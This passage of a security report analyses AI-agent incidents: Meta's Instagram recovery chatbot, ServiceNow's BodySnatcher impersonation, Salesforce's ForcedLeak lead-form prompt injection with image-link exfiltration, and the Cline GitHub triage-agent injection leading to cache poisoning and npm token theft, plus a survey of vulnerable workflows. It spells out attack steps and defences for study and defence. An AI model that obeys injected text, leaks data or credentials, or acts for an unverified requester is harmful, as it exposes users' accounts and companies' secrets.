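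Several outside commentators blame the model. *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (Schneier, 2026) says that Meta has probably blocked this particular tactic but that there are many others, which "cannot be blocked as a class". Schneier concludes that chatbots based on language models are not trustworthy enough for this job. The Decoder calls the case essentially a prompt injection, because a model can't reliably tell a harmless request from a malicious one. But it adds that the software the AI could call lacked a fixed check, such as a confirmation sent to the original address.

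Meta has an interest in its version being believed, since it sells AI agents to businesses and decided to keep its own running. But the public evidence mostly supports it. The request 404 Media quotes from one video is short and plain, and a locked-out owner could have typed the same words. The claim of ownership was false, but nothing in the request depended on confusing the model. Meta also told the attorneys general that it would repair the comparison of addresses before relaunching the tool, which suggests that the comparison had not been working properly.

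The model accepted the attacker's claim, or at least did nothing to stop it. It is not known whether the model could see the address on file, or whether it chose where to send the link or only passed on the new address. Either way, the recovery code lacked the authorization check that should have blocked the request after the model let it through.

The location of the fault decides the remedy. If it were in the model's judgement, Meta would need a more suspicious model, better filters or no chatbot at all. Suppose a wary model refused 99 out of 100 fraudulent requests and each attempt was independent of the others. An attacker who tried 100 times would still have a chance of

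1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

of getting through at least once. With a working comparison, even the most gullible model could only ask the code to send a link to a stranger's address, and the code would refuse every time. That also answers part of Schneier's objection. New wordings can't defeat a check that never reads the wording.

His objection is much stronger for owners who have lost their old mailbox. They are among the people who most need help, but a strict comparison rejects them along with the thieves. Helping them means weighing other evidence, and if a model does this, attackers can keep trying different stories on it. The Decoder suggests sending a notification to a device the owner has already verified, which would help anyone who still has their phone. For the rest, the obvious fallback is a human reviewer, and The Next Web assumes that one would have checked the caller's identity. That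 may be optimistic, since Ian Goldin of Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, whom Krebs quotes, points out that attackers also talk human support staff into giving away accounts.

Security professionals commenting on the case mostly called for controls on the assistant's actions. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift says in Khaleej Times' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) that Meta gave the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls". Muhammad Yahya Patel of Huntress argues in TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (2026) that an AI system able to reset passwords needs the same access controls and verification as any other privileged system.

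Meta's response was narrower than its letter first suggests. In the letter, Meta said it had disabled "the AI-assisted support tool", which it calls High Touch Support, and begun reviewing similar recovery procedures across its platforms. According to the internal documents, Meta left all its products on and paused one experiment, "IG Forgot Password Chat". Both accounts can be true if the experiment was the route into the faulty code. In that case, the feature that failed was one Meta was still testing on real accounts.

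### Why two-factor authentication held

Two-factor authentication requires something besides the password at login, usually a code from the owner's phone or an authenticator app. According to Meta's letter, an attacker who had reset a password could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication.

Early coverage was unclear about whether the attackers had bypassed two-factor authentication. The Decoder reported that they had. Engadget issued a correction on 10 June saying that attackers had targeted accounts protected by two-factor authentication with password resets but had not taken them over. According to Krebs, the hackers behind the video said the same, and they had little reason to understate what they could do. Krebs adds that even text-message codes, the weakest form Instagram offers, would probably have blocked the attack.

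The protection worked because it was independent of the assistant. The faulty recovery code could give an attacker a new password, but the login system still required something on the owner's device, which the attacker could not get through the chat. A second check inside the recovery conversation would have been less useful if it relied on the same unproven claims, as the location check did.

The two factors can easily lose their independence. Meta lists setting up two-factor authentication among the assistant's functions. If an assistant could also replace the phone registered to a locked account, a single unverified request might defeat both factors. Services will be strongly tempted to automate this, because people lose their phones as well as access to their email. Two-factor authentication was also optional, so it didn't protect the up to 20,225 accounts whose owners hadn't turned it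 on.

### Whether this was a breach

Meta objected to calling the incident a data breach. According to The Decoder, the company said that nobody had intruded into its systems and that users' accounts were secure. The CyberSec Guru replied that the claim about intrusion was technically true but made little difference to someone who had lost a valuable username overnight.

Meta's point that nobody broke into its systems describes the method but reveals little about the harm, since nobody broke into Hardy's compiler either. The claim that accounts were secure is much harder to defend for the period before the fix. In its letter of 5 June, Meta listed what an attacker could have reached, including private messages, phone numbers, dates of birth and linked services, and said it didn't know what, if anything, anyone had accessed.

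Some owners had a much easier time getting their accounts back than others. Jane Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, told Reuters that it took five to ten minutes to reinstate hers. Other victims told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human. The CyberSec Guru says that Meta's manual review of a disputed account takes days, by which time the thief may have sold the username.

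## ServiceNow and Salesforce: a forged requester and an anonymous web form

Meta's recovery code sent a reset link without confirming that the requester owned the account. ServiceNow and Salesforce, which sell software for running large businesses, each had a named user on record when their AI agents acted, but security researchers still got the agents to work for a stranger. The requester's identity was forged at ServiceNow, while at Salesforce the named user was a real employee but a stranger had written the text that steered the agent.

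### How an email address became an identity

Employees use ServiceNow to order equipment, file support tickets and look up company guidance. Each customer has its own copy of the platform, called an instance. Employees can also use ServiceNow from Slack or Microsoft Teams through a chatbot called Virtual Agent, without logging in to ServiceNow. Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a firm that sells security for business software, found a flaw that let outsiders talk to Virtual Agent as any user they chose, which he named BodySnatcher.

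A conversation that starts outside ServiceNow involves two separate questions of identity:

1. The outside program, for example Slack, presents a fixed secret to prove that it is an approved integration.
2. The program passes on something that identifies the person typing, and ServiceNow links that person to an account. Whatever he does in the conversation then happens with that account's rights.

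The second step depends on the first. Slack has already signed the employee in, so ServiceNow can rely on Slack to report who he is, as long as nobody else can present Slack's secret.

When ServiceNow added AI agents to its platform, it also added connections that let outside agents communicate with them. ServiceNow used the same secret for these connections in every customer's instance, so anyone who learned it could use it on any customer where the connections were active. The connections also matched people to accounts by email address alone, without asking for a second factor. A stranger with the secret and an administrator's work email address, which is seldom hard to find, could therefore impersonate that administrator.

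The attack required both faults. Virtual Agent would still have treated a stranger who had only the secret as an unauthenticated outsider. Linking by email would have been much harder to abuse if each customer had had its own secret, but it would still have been weak, because anyone who stole a company's secret could have posed as any of its employees.

Multi-factor authentication and single sign-on, which lets employees use one company login for many programs, didn't stop the attacker because his conversation never passed through the login page. The Instagram thieves, by contrast, still had to log in.

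### What an agent could do with an administrator's rights

AppOmni judged the forged identity a fairly small risk on its own. If a company let the chatbot hand conversations over to people, an attacker could have sent its support staff a message that seemed to come from a colleague, but couldn't have read the reply, which went to an address fixed in advance.

The AI agents made the flaw far more serious. ServiceNow had built a separate interface for outside agents, which required a ServiceNow account. Costello found that this interface converted each request into the chatbot's format and put it in the chatbot's queue. An attacker without an account could send the same kind of request through the chatbot's own interface, which didn't require one. An agent could be called from a channel as long as it was active and the user had the necessary permissions, which an attacker could get by posing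 as an administrator. People who worked with the platform had generally believed that a company also had to deploy the agent to that channel first.

ServiceNow also shipped example agents with its Now Assist AI application. One of them could create records in any table, including those that hold user accounts and their roles. In his demonstration, Costello posed as an administrator and asked this agent for a new account with the administrator role. He then set a password for the account through the ordinary forgotten-password page and logged in.

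As a safeguard, the agent worked in a supervised mode and asked for confirmation before creating each record. Costello never saw these questions, because they too went to the fixed address, but he sent his approval anyway and the agent accepted it as the administrator's. The safeguard could have stopped him only if the questions had reached the real administrator some other way, such as through a prompt on her phone.

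The intersection rule shows where the decision went wrong. Here W is whatever the agent's tools can do.

- Correct result: R(outsider) ∩ W ∩ T = nothing
- ServiceNow's result: R(administrator) ∩ W ∩ T = {create an account, grant the administrator role, and much else}

The task T hardly restricted anything, because the example agent's job was to manage records in general. If the company's only active agent had opened support tickets, the impostor could have opened a false ticket. Costello similarly told TechInformed that an attacker could do more at a company that had built more agents for powerful or sensitive actions.

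BodySnatcher is therefore a case of forged identity and not quite workflow identity hijacking, since the agent used the administrator's rights rather than a broad account of its own. The attack also contained no prompt injection for a filter to find, although AppOmni ends its report by advertising a product that blocks injection attacks in real time.

### Severity, fixes and signs of use

ServiceNow wrote the flaw's entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. ServiceNow rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or critical, on version 4.0 of CVSS, the usual severity scale. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-12420* gives a score of 9.8, which probably comes from an older version of the scale. NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail* repeats ServiceNow's score and adds none of its own.

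| Component | Affected versions | First fixed versions |
|---|---|---|
| Now Assist AI Agents | 5.0.24 to 5.1.17, and 5.2.0 to 5.2.18 | 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 |
| Virtual Agent API | Up to 3.15.1, and 4.0.0 to 4.0.3 | 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 |

The version numbers come from AppOmni. ServiceNow's entry lists a slightly later first affected version of Now Assist AI Agents, 5.0.26. It classifies the flaw as "execution with unnecessary privileges", which describes the all-purpose example agent reasonably well, but the outsider got in because the software failed to verify his identity.

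AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October by replacing the shared credentials and removing the example agent. AppOmni reports that ServiceNow emailed customers about the flaw the same day. According to CyberScoop, the fix covered most of the instances that ServiceNow hosts, while customers who run their own received a patch to install. Those customers had about ten weeks before the flaw became widely known through the public advisory of 12 January 2026, a date that the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *ServiceNow security advisory (AV26-022)* (2026) confirms.

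There is no public evidence that anyone used BodySnatcher. Red Hot Cyber quotes ServiceNow's advisory, in which the company said it knew of no exploitation against customers, and a note that the US cybersecurity agency CISA attached to the MITRE entry two days later lists exploitation as "none". But such an attack would be hard to see. Costello told TechInformed that conversation logs don't reveal whether someone spoofed the user who began the conversation. An investigator would have to notice that the administrator's request came from an unfamiliar internet address, or that an agent had created an account with an outside email address. ThaiCERT's *ServiceNow Warns of Severe RCE Vulnerability in AI Platform* (2026) reports that attackers exploited a different ServiceNow flaw, CVE-2026-6875, in July 2026.

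Costello also told TechInformed that all ServiceNow customers were at risk because they all received the example agent by default. His own report makes a narrower claim, that the agent came with the Now Assist AI application. AppOmni called BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability yet found, but that claim is harder to assess, and the company has a commercial interest in making it.

AppOmni's advice is still sound, and ServiceNow's customers can follow most of it with tools they already have. The most useful measure is to require a second factor when linking an outside person to an account, which would have stopped Costello before he reached any agent. AppOmni warns that changing the setting isn't enough, because the script that does the linking must also issue the challenge and verify the answer. It also recommends reviewing agents before deployment and switching off unused ones,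 which ServiceNow's control panel flags after more than 90 days without use. Unused agents were a risk here because the impostor could reach any agent that was still active.

### A sales lead that waited for an employee

A year before Noma Labs named workflow identity hijacking, it found a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with a company's customer records. Noma called the flaw ForcedLeak and published its report on 25 September 2025. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) is a full repost of that report on a security forum.

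The way in was Web-to-Lead, a Salesforce feature that puts a form on a public website or a trade-show stand and saves each entry as a sales lead, meaning a record of a possible customer. The attack went as follows:

1. A stranger fills in the form and writes instructions for the agent in the description field. Salesforce stores them with the lead.
2. Some time later, an employee asks Agentforce to look at the lead, answer the person's questions and draft a reply.
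3. The agent reads the stored text along with the employee's request and follows both. It looks up the email addresses of the company's other leads.
4. Its answer contains a link to an image, with the addresses written into the link. The attempt to load the image delivers them to the stranger's server.

The last step is the one GeminiJack used. Noma chose the description field because it accepts 42,000 characters, or roughly 7,000 words, while the fields for names, company and email accept 40 or 80.

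In Noma's test, the employee told the agent to answer the lead's questions. Salespeople surely ask for this, but it gave the stranger's text some authority. Answering a question about prices would have served the employee's task, like the recipe in Siu and colleagues' example, but listing other customers' addresses did not, and nothing in Agentforce distinguished between the two requests. Noma had already asked the agent a question about mixing colours to check how closely it kept to sales work, and the agent answered it.

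The email workflow that Levi later described ran as soon as a message arrived. With ForcedLeak, the stranger's input only created a record, and an employee's question triggered the attack, possibly days or months later. Noma notes that the text could lie dormant until someone made a routine request.

This delay defeats several otherwise sensible controls. Checking who started the run doesn't reveal the attack, because an employee started it. Companies can't simply reject submissions from outsiders, because the form exists for them. The stored text can also affect the agent each time someone asks about that lead, and screening new entries doesn't remove text already in the database. Noma therefore advised customers to search existing leads for unusual instructions as well as filter new ones.

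### What could leave, and by which address

In its demonstration, Noma asked for the number of leads and their email addresses. It lists much more data as at risk, including customers' contact details, the sales pipeline, internal communications and records of dealings going back years. It also warns that attackers could alter records or move into connected systems. These are projections, and what an attacker could reach or change would depend on what each company had allowed its agent to read and do.

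Salesforce's pages had a content security policy, which tells the browser which domains it may load images from. One domain on the list had expired, and Noma bought it for $5. Salesforce had approved the domain by name, so the approval still applied after the sale and the data could be sent there. According to the report that Nytro reposted, the theft would have been impossible without a way past this policy.

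Noma rates the severity at 9.4 out of 10. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports an initial rating of 9.1. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* page gives no matching score, and its entries for the summer and autumn of 2025 don't mention ForcedLeak. The Register (2025) reports that the flaw didn't require a CVE. The score is therefore best read as Noma's own estimate. Salesforce declined to tell The Register whether anyone had abused the flaw, so, unlike ServiceNow, it has not denied that anyone did.

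Noma reported ForcedLeak on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. Salesforce took back the expired domain. *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) reports that on 8 September the company also began enforcing a list of trusted addresses, so its agents can no longer send output anywhere else. The company's alert, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), describes the measure as protection against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection". Salesforce evidently expected some injections to succeed, and this fix doesn't stop the agent from obeying a stranger's text in a lead.

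The new control is another list of approved domains, so it depends on the same kind of upkeep that had failed. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* says administrators must add every outside domain their agents use, may use wildcards, and should note that each entry applies to the whole organization, not only to agents. An administrator who approves a survey company's domain and forgets about it when the company closes could reopen the same gap. Salesforce has kept the approach for a newer agent, which removes web addresses unless an administrator has listed them as trusted, according to the company's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*.

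In August 2025 Salesforce had also begun to require human confirmation for standard Agentforce actions as a defence against prompt injection. The actions named on its advisories page, which include updating a contact, cancelling an order and resetting a password, all change something, whereas ForcedLeak needed only a lookup and an image. Confirmation is more likely to work at Salesforce than it was at ServiceNow when the person answering is a genuine employee. An employee who reads the request before agreeing might wonder why a routine reply involves a password reset.

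Seven months after Salesforce began to enforce its list, the security company Capsule reported that attackers could still manipulate Agentforce through a public lead form. Its attack, PipeLeak, began the same way as ForcedLeak. According to longform.social, a stranger put instructions in the form, and the agent carried them out when an employee asked it to review the lead. Capsule found a similar weakness in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, where data leaked even though Microsoft's safety mechanisms had flagged the behaviour as suspicious. Both companies issued patches, according to the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026).

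### Why the user's identity was not enough

Passing on the requester's identity would have helped a great deal in the finance director's case, provided the workflow could authenticate the sender, but it would not have been enough at ServiceNow or Salesforce.

| | ServiceNow | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|
| User on record | An administrator | An employee |
| Whether that user had made a request | No | Yes |
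| Author of the harmful instructions | The outsider | The outsider |
| When the agent acted on them | During the outsider's conversation | When an employee asked about the lead |
| Result of checking the user's rights | The administrator may create accounts | The employee may read leads |
| Check that was missing | Proof that the requester was the administrator | Whether the lookup and the outgoing link belonged to the task |

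ServiceNow already passed on an identity, and the connected systems accepted it. A stricter permission system would still have given the impostor the real administrator's access, which covered nearly everything. The platform needed better proof of identity before linking the outsider to an account. A separate secret for each customer would have helped, and a second factor from the account's owner would have helped more, because stealing the secret wouldn't provide it.

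In the Salesforce case, the employee's identity was genuine, and a second factor would only have confirmed it. Noma did not report whose permissions the agent used to look up the other leads. If it used a broad service account, switching to the employee's permissions could have reduced the loss, particularly if she handled only a few customers. But reading leads is part of a salesperson's job, so her permissions would often have allowed the lookup.

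For the request in Noma's test, the sets are roughly

- R = {read this lead, read other leads, draft a reply}
- T = {read this lead, draft a reply}

and enforcing T would have blocked the lookup. T is not always so convenient. Suppose the employee asks how this lead compares with others from the same trade show. The other leads are now part of the task, and the agent has a good reason to have their details in front of it when it reads the stranger's instructions. What remains to be controlled is where those details may go.

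The system could treat the stranger as a requester too, and allow only actions that both the stranger and the employee are authorized to request. That would protect the other leads, but it would also stop the agent from making the comparison, even though the employee is entitled to it and the stranger need never see the result. A more precise rule would let the employee's request determine what the agent reads, and prevent text from the form from determining where anything is sent. To enforce this rule, the system has to track which text came from the form, even after it has been stored for months in a database alongside the company's own notes.

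## Issue-triage agents on GitHub: the Cline compromise and a survey of 13,392 workflows

At Salesforce, a stranger's text stayed in a database until an employee asked the agent about it. On GitHub, where many software projects keep their code, a stranger can start the agent directly by opening an issue, which is a public bug report or request. Busy projects receive more issues than their maintainers can read, so some use a language model to triage them, which means labeling and answering them. At Cline, a popular AI coding tool, the triage agent gave anyone with a GitHub account a possible route to the credentials for publishing Cline. In February 2026, someone used one of those credentials to publish a tampered version.

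### What an outsider can start

GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, runs jobs that maintainers define in workflow files. Each file names the events that trigger it, and each job runs on a machine, usually temporary, called a runner. According to Microsoft, a runner may receive the project's code, issue text, cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages and keys for other companies' services.

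The runner also gets a token for GitHub itself. GitHub issues a new one before each job, and it expires when the job finishes, or after six hours at most on GitHub's own runners, so a thief has little time to use it. But because it is an installation access token, a job started by a new issue gets the same permissions whether a stranger or a maintainer opened the issue. The publishing tokens and outside keys are standing credentials, which last much longer because the maintainers store them in advance.

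GitHub is more careful with outsiders' code than with their text. To propose a change to a project, an outsider edits their own copy, called a fork, and submits a pull request. The event that starts the resulting job determines what the job can do.

| Event | Who can cause it on a public project | Whose workflow code runs | Access the job gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pull_request` from a fork | Anyone | The outsider's | A read-only token and no other secrets |
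| `pull_request_target` | Anyone | The project's | Can include a read/write token and secrets |
| New issue or comment | Anyone | The project's | Whatever the workflow's author grants |
| `push` | People with write access | The version they pushed | Whatever the workflow's author grants |
| Schedule | Nobody, since the clock starts it | The project's | Whatever the workflow's author grants |

GitHub justifies the broader access in the second row by saying that only the project's own, trusted code runs. This reasoning works for an ordinary script, such as the job in GitHub's documentation that adds the label "triage" when someone opens an issue, because nothing the person writes can change that label. But an agent reads the text and decides what to do, so an outsider can influence the job without changing its code.

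GitHub (2026) closed an older gap in June by making its standard tool for fetching code refuse the most common ways of loading an outsider's version into a `pull_request_target` job. The change doesn't cover jobs started by comments, and it wouldn't have helped Cline, because that attack needed only an issue title. In March, GitHub (2026) had also announced that organizations would be able to set rules on which people and events may trigger workflows. A project could use such rules to keep strangers away from its agents, but this would defeat the purpose of a triage agent, which is to read what strangers write.

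### From an issue title to Cline's release credentials

Cline can be installed as a code editor extension or a command-line program. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added a workflow in which Anthropic's Claude read each new issue, investigated it and replied. Within days, the security researcher Adnan Khan found a flaw in the workflow. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) explains how the flaw worked.

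The workflow used Anthropic's Claude Code action, a ready-made component for running Claude inside a GitHub job. By default, the action runs only for people with write permission to the project. Cline turned off this check with a setting that admits every user, presumably because most people who report bugs don't have write permission. Cline also gave Claude a shell to run commands on the runner, along with tools for editing files and fetching web pages.

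The workflow inserted each issue's title directly into Claude's instructions. Khan found that a title made to look like a technical message could get Claude to install a package chosen by an attacker. Installing the package ran its code before Claude could inspect it. He tested this on a copy of the repository with his own API key, and Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models at the time, complied in every attempt.

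The workflow's settings suggested that little could go wrong. The token could read the code and write to issues, and the only other secret was a key for Anthropic's service. But the settings understated what the job could do:

- R, the rights of someone opening an issue = {read public code, get an answer}
- W according to the settings = {read public code, write to issues, call Claude}
- W in practice = {all of these, run any command on the runner, write to the project's cache}

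The cache stores files such as software libraries so that later jobs don't have to download them again. At the time, any workflow running on the project's main branch could write to the same cache, even one that didn't need caching. Cline's nightly release job read from this cache. The job published a test version at about 2 a.m. UTC and held the publishing tokens.

An attacker could not overwrite a cache entry, and the triage token didn't let him delete one. But once a project's cache exceeds 10 GB, GitHub discards the entries that have gone unused longest. The attacker could fill the cache until GitHub discarded the genuine libraries, then store his own files under the same names. Khan notes that this had recently become much easier, because since 20 November 2025 GitHub had discarded the excess immediately instead of every 24 hours. The nightly job would load the attacker's files and run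 them with access to the publishing tokens.

A check on who started the nightly job would have passed, because the job ran on a schedule. As with ForcedLeak, the stranger's input was already stored as data when a more trusted process used it.

The nightly tokens could also publish production versions. The two marketplaces for editor extensions, VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, issue tokens that cover a publisher rather than a single extension, and Cline used one publisher for its test and production versions. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, a token covers a package, and Cline used the same package for both. Cline told Khan that its production release workflow required a maintainer's approval. That left fewer ways to steal a token, but someone who already had one could publish without running the workflow.

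### The wrong token

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email, and tried to reach Cline three more times before publishing his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes of publication, according to its own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026). The company then began to replace its publishing credentials.

Cline replaced the tokens for both extension marketplaces, but on npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Staff checked their work on npm's management page for the organization, which showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one.

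On 10 February someone emailed Khan anonymously, claiming to hold working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. Khan passed this warning on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every publishing token. The claim was correct about npm but apparently wrong about OpenVSX, since Rizwan says Cline had replaced that token on 9 February.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Apart from the version number, the only change was an instruction that installed OpenClaw, a genuine open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the tampered one as deprecated seven minutes later. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) shows that the advisory reached the public database on 19 February.

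StepSecurity, a security company, counted roughly 4,000 downloads over those eight hours, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Probably fewer people were affected, because automated builds also download packages. Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. The attack did not affect the editor extensions, which account for most of Cline's millions of installs.

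Rizwan calls the payload benign and the impact low. The attacker added no malware, and Cline compared the files and found the main program identical to the previous version. But the payload installed an AI agent that users had not asked for, and the attacker could have used the same token to deliver malware.

The thief probably got the token through the triage agent. Khan found odd failures in Cline's nightly release jobs between 31 January and 3 February that matched traces left by Cacheract, a tool he had written to demonstrate attacks on GitHub's cache. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* is more definite and says that an account named "glthub-actions" found Khan's proof of concept before he published it and used the triage workflow to steal the secrets. But Khan calls the triage workflow only the most obvious path, and SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that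 nobody has publicly confirmed how the theft happened. If the theft caused those failures, it happened while Khan's report was still unanswered, and Cline could have prevented it by acting on the report in January.

Cline's repairs, Khan's advice and a later change by GitHub each break the chain at a different point.

| Link in the chain | What allowed it | Repair or advice |
|---|---|---|
| Issue to agent | The action admitted every user | Cline removed its AI triage workflows |
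| Agent to runner | Claude had a shell | Cline will limit future automation to reading, with no shell |
| Runner to release job | Both jobs used one cache | Cline removed the cache from publishing jobs, and GitHub later restricted writing to it |
| Test version to production | The same tokens covered both | Khan recommends separate packages and publisher accounts |
| Stolen token to npm | The token remained valid | Cline no longer keeps long-lived npm tokens |

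Cline also now requires staff to test that a replaced credential has stopped working, instead of relying on a management page alone.

The third repair protects the most projects. On 26 June, GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that a job can read the shared cache but not write to it if an outsider can trigger the event that starts the job and the job runs in the context of the main branch. A job that starts when someone opens an issue meets both conditions. The restriction slows down some legitimate workflows, but it protects projects even if their maintainers don't know about the Cline compromise. It doesn't protect the secrets that a triage job holds, such as the key for Anthropic's service.

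### Following a stranger's text through a workflow

Cline combined several risky settings. To find out how often other projects do something similar, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) searched public projects for workflows in which an outsider's text could influence an agent or a script. They distinguish two patterns in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*.

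In the first pattern, which they call prompt-to-agent, the text enters the prompt of an agent that can act on it, as at Cline. In the second, prompt-to-script, the text enters a model's prompt and an ordinary script acts on the model's answer, so the model itself may have no tools.

A workflow for sorting issues about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, put the title and body of each new issue into a prompt and asked Codex to choose labels. A second job read the answer and applied the labels. An outsider might have influenced Codex directly, or used Codex's answer to influence the second job.

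Wang and colleagues built a tool called TaintAWI, which uses a standard technique known as taint analysis. The technique marks data from an untrusted source as tainted and follows it through a program to see whether it can reach a place where it could do harm. TaintAWI works as follows:

1. It starts from a catalogue of 1,033 ready-made components, mostly for calling AI models. The catalogue records which inputs become part of a prompt, which outputs contain the model's answer and whether the component checks who triggered it.
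2. It converts each workflow into a graph of how values pass between steps, jobs and scripts.
3. It marks everything an outsider can write, such as issue titles, comments and branch names, and follows these values through the graph.
4. If a marked value enters a model's prompt, it marks all of that model's outputs too.
5. It discards any path that a check on the user would block.

The fourth step is the main addition to earlier tools. For a call A to a model, with prompt inputs P(A) and outputs O(A), the rule is

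if any p in P(A) is tainted, then every o in O(A) is tainted.

Ordinary taint analysis follows copies of the data. This doesn't work for a model, because its answer can do what an attacker asks without repeating any of the attacker's words. TaintAWI therefore treats every model answer as tainted. Without this rule, the tool found only 103 of the flaws that Wang and colleagues confirmed, and none of the prompt-to-script kind.

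In the fifth step, TaintAWI accepts checks such as a list of permitted users or a label that only a maintainer can apply. It does not count a prompt that tells the model to ignore injected instructions, because the same model reads the prompt together with the hostile text.

### What the 496 flaws mean

The survey covered 13,392 workflows in 10,792 repositories. TaintAWI reported 519 possible flaws, and after reviewing each one by hand, Wang and colleagues confirmed 496 as exploitable under their threat model. The tool's precision, the share of its reports that were correct, was therefore

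496 / 519 ≈ 95.6%.

The share of workflows with a confirmed flaw was much smaller:

496 / 13,392 ≈ 3.7%.

The confirmed flaws were in 440 repositories, about 4 per cent of the surveyed projects that use AI components. The survey couldn't examine private repositories.

The threat model assumes an attacker with the access of an ordinary member of the public, who can open issues, comment or submit pull requests, but can't change the project's workflow files, settings, protected branches or secrets. It also assumes that nobody has compromised GitHub, the runner, the model's provider or a maintainer's account. These assumptions are reasonable.

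TaintAWI reads workflow files without running them, so a "confirmed" flaw is a path from an outsider's text to a prompt or a sensitive operation with no effective check along it. This doesn't establish whether a particular model would follow a hostile instruction. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some paths may be difficult to exploit in practice, for instance because a secret is missing or the workflow fails to run.

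For the same reasons, 496 is a count of openings for attack, not of attacks. The study didn't search for victims, and some of the workflows may not be in use. Wang and colleagues gave priority to reporting 187 of the 343 flaws that were new to the public. These were in repositories that had at least one star, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, or at least one successful workflow run. The other 156 were apparently in repositories with neither.

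The survey also misses some flaws. Wang and colleagues found 13 real flaws in a random sample of 400 alerts that four other tools raised but TaintAWI did not. They also excluded attacks on the cache, so TaintAWI could have flagged Cline's triage workflow but would not have traced the attack through the cache to the release job.

The flaws were very unevenly distributed. Dividing each component's confirmed flaws by the number of workflows that use it gives a rough flaw rate.

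| Component | Workflows using it | Confirmed flaws | Approximate rate | Built-in check on the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's AI Inference | 795 | 393 | 49% | No |
| Google's Gemini CLI action | 244 | 31 | 13% | No |
| Anthropic's Claude Code base action | 227 | 20 | 9% | No |
| OpenAI's Codex action | 492 | 14 | 3% | Yes |
| Anthropic's Claude Code action | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% | Yes |

The two components with a built-in check have by far the lowest rates. Part of the difference may come from how people use them, since a maintainer who asks Claude to review a change has less need to let strangers use it. But other results also suggest that defaults matter. Before considering any checks, TaintAWI found 881 workflows in which an outsider's text could reach a prompt or a script. A check built into the component protected 335 of them, while only 56 had an effective check added by the workflow's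 author. Only 21 of the 1,033 components in the catalogue offer a check on the user.

The high rate for AI Inference means the typical flaw in the survey differs from Cline's. AI Inference mainly returns text, and the danger comes from the script that uses that text. Many of these scripts only post comments or apply labels, so an attacker might only be able to place a misleading summary under an issue.

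Some scripts are more dangerous. GitHub's official template for summarizing new issues inserted the model's answer directly into a shell command, so a quotation mark in the answer could end the intended text early and cause the runner to treat the rest as commands. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but existing copies weren't updated, and 93 of TaintAWI's 519 reports were for workflows that used the old version. Without them, the rate for AI Inference would still be above 40 per cent.

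An official example from Google had a more subtle fault. A model sorted a batch of issues and returned a label for each. The script checked that the labels were on an approved list, but not that the issue numbers belonged to the batch, so one person's issue could cause the script to relabel someone else's. The script checked the action but not the resource, which is the same kind of mistake as letting Alder's competitor fetch an invoice because the workflow sends invoices. Google fixed the example after Wang and colleagues reported the fault.

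Of the 187 priority cases, 102 were in repositories with no private channel for security reports. Wang and colleagues formally reported the other 85 and received 26 replies. By the time they wrote, 24 cases had been accepted or fixed.

### What Google, Anthropic and GitHub changed

Other researchers tested particular products by attacking them, so their results show that models do follow such instructions, at least in the configurations tested.

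The earliest of these reports, Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, came out in December 2025, the same month Cline added its triage agent. It describes an attack on the triage workflow for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The triage agent had no general shell and could only print text and view, comment on or edit issues, but it had access to several keys and tokens. Daelman tested the attack on a private copy with test credentials. A hostile issue made the agent write those credentials into the issue's own text, which anyone could have read on a public project. Google fixed the workflow within four days. Daelman works for Aikido Security, which sells tools for finding such flaws. He says at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected but doesn't name them.

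Daelman and Wang's group disagree about one defence. Wang and colleagues advise maintainers to put only an issue's number into the prompt and let the agent fetch the text with a restricted command. Daelman reports that when Claude Code's check on the user is off, an attacker can almost always obtain a privileged token, even if Claude fetches the text itself. Daelman's finding is more convincing, because the model reads the same words either way. It also means the survey may have missed some workflows that fetch the text this way, since TaintAWI traces values through the workflow file, where only a harmless number would appear.

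In April 2026 the researcher Aonan Guan published attacks on three agents under the name "Comment and Control". According to ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a repost of his account, the attacker needs no server of his own because he sends instructions and collects stolen credentials through GitHub. Guan used a pull request's title to make Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review reveal keys in what looked like a security finding. With two researchers from Johns Hopkins University, he got Google's Gemini action to post its key in a public comment.

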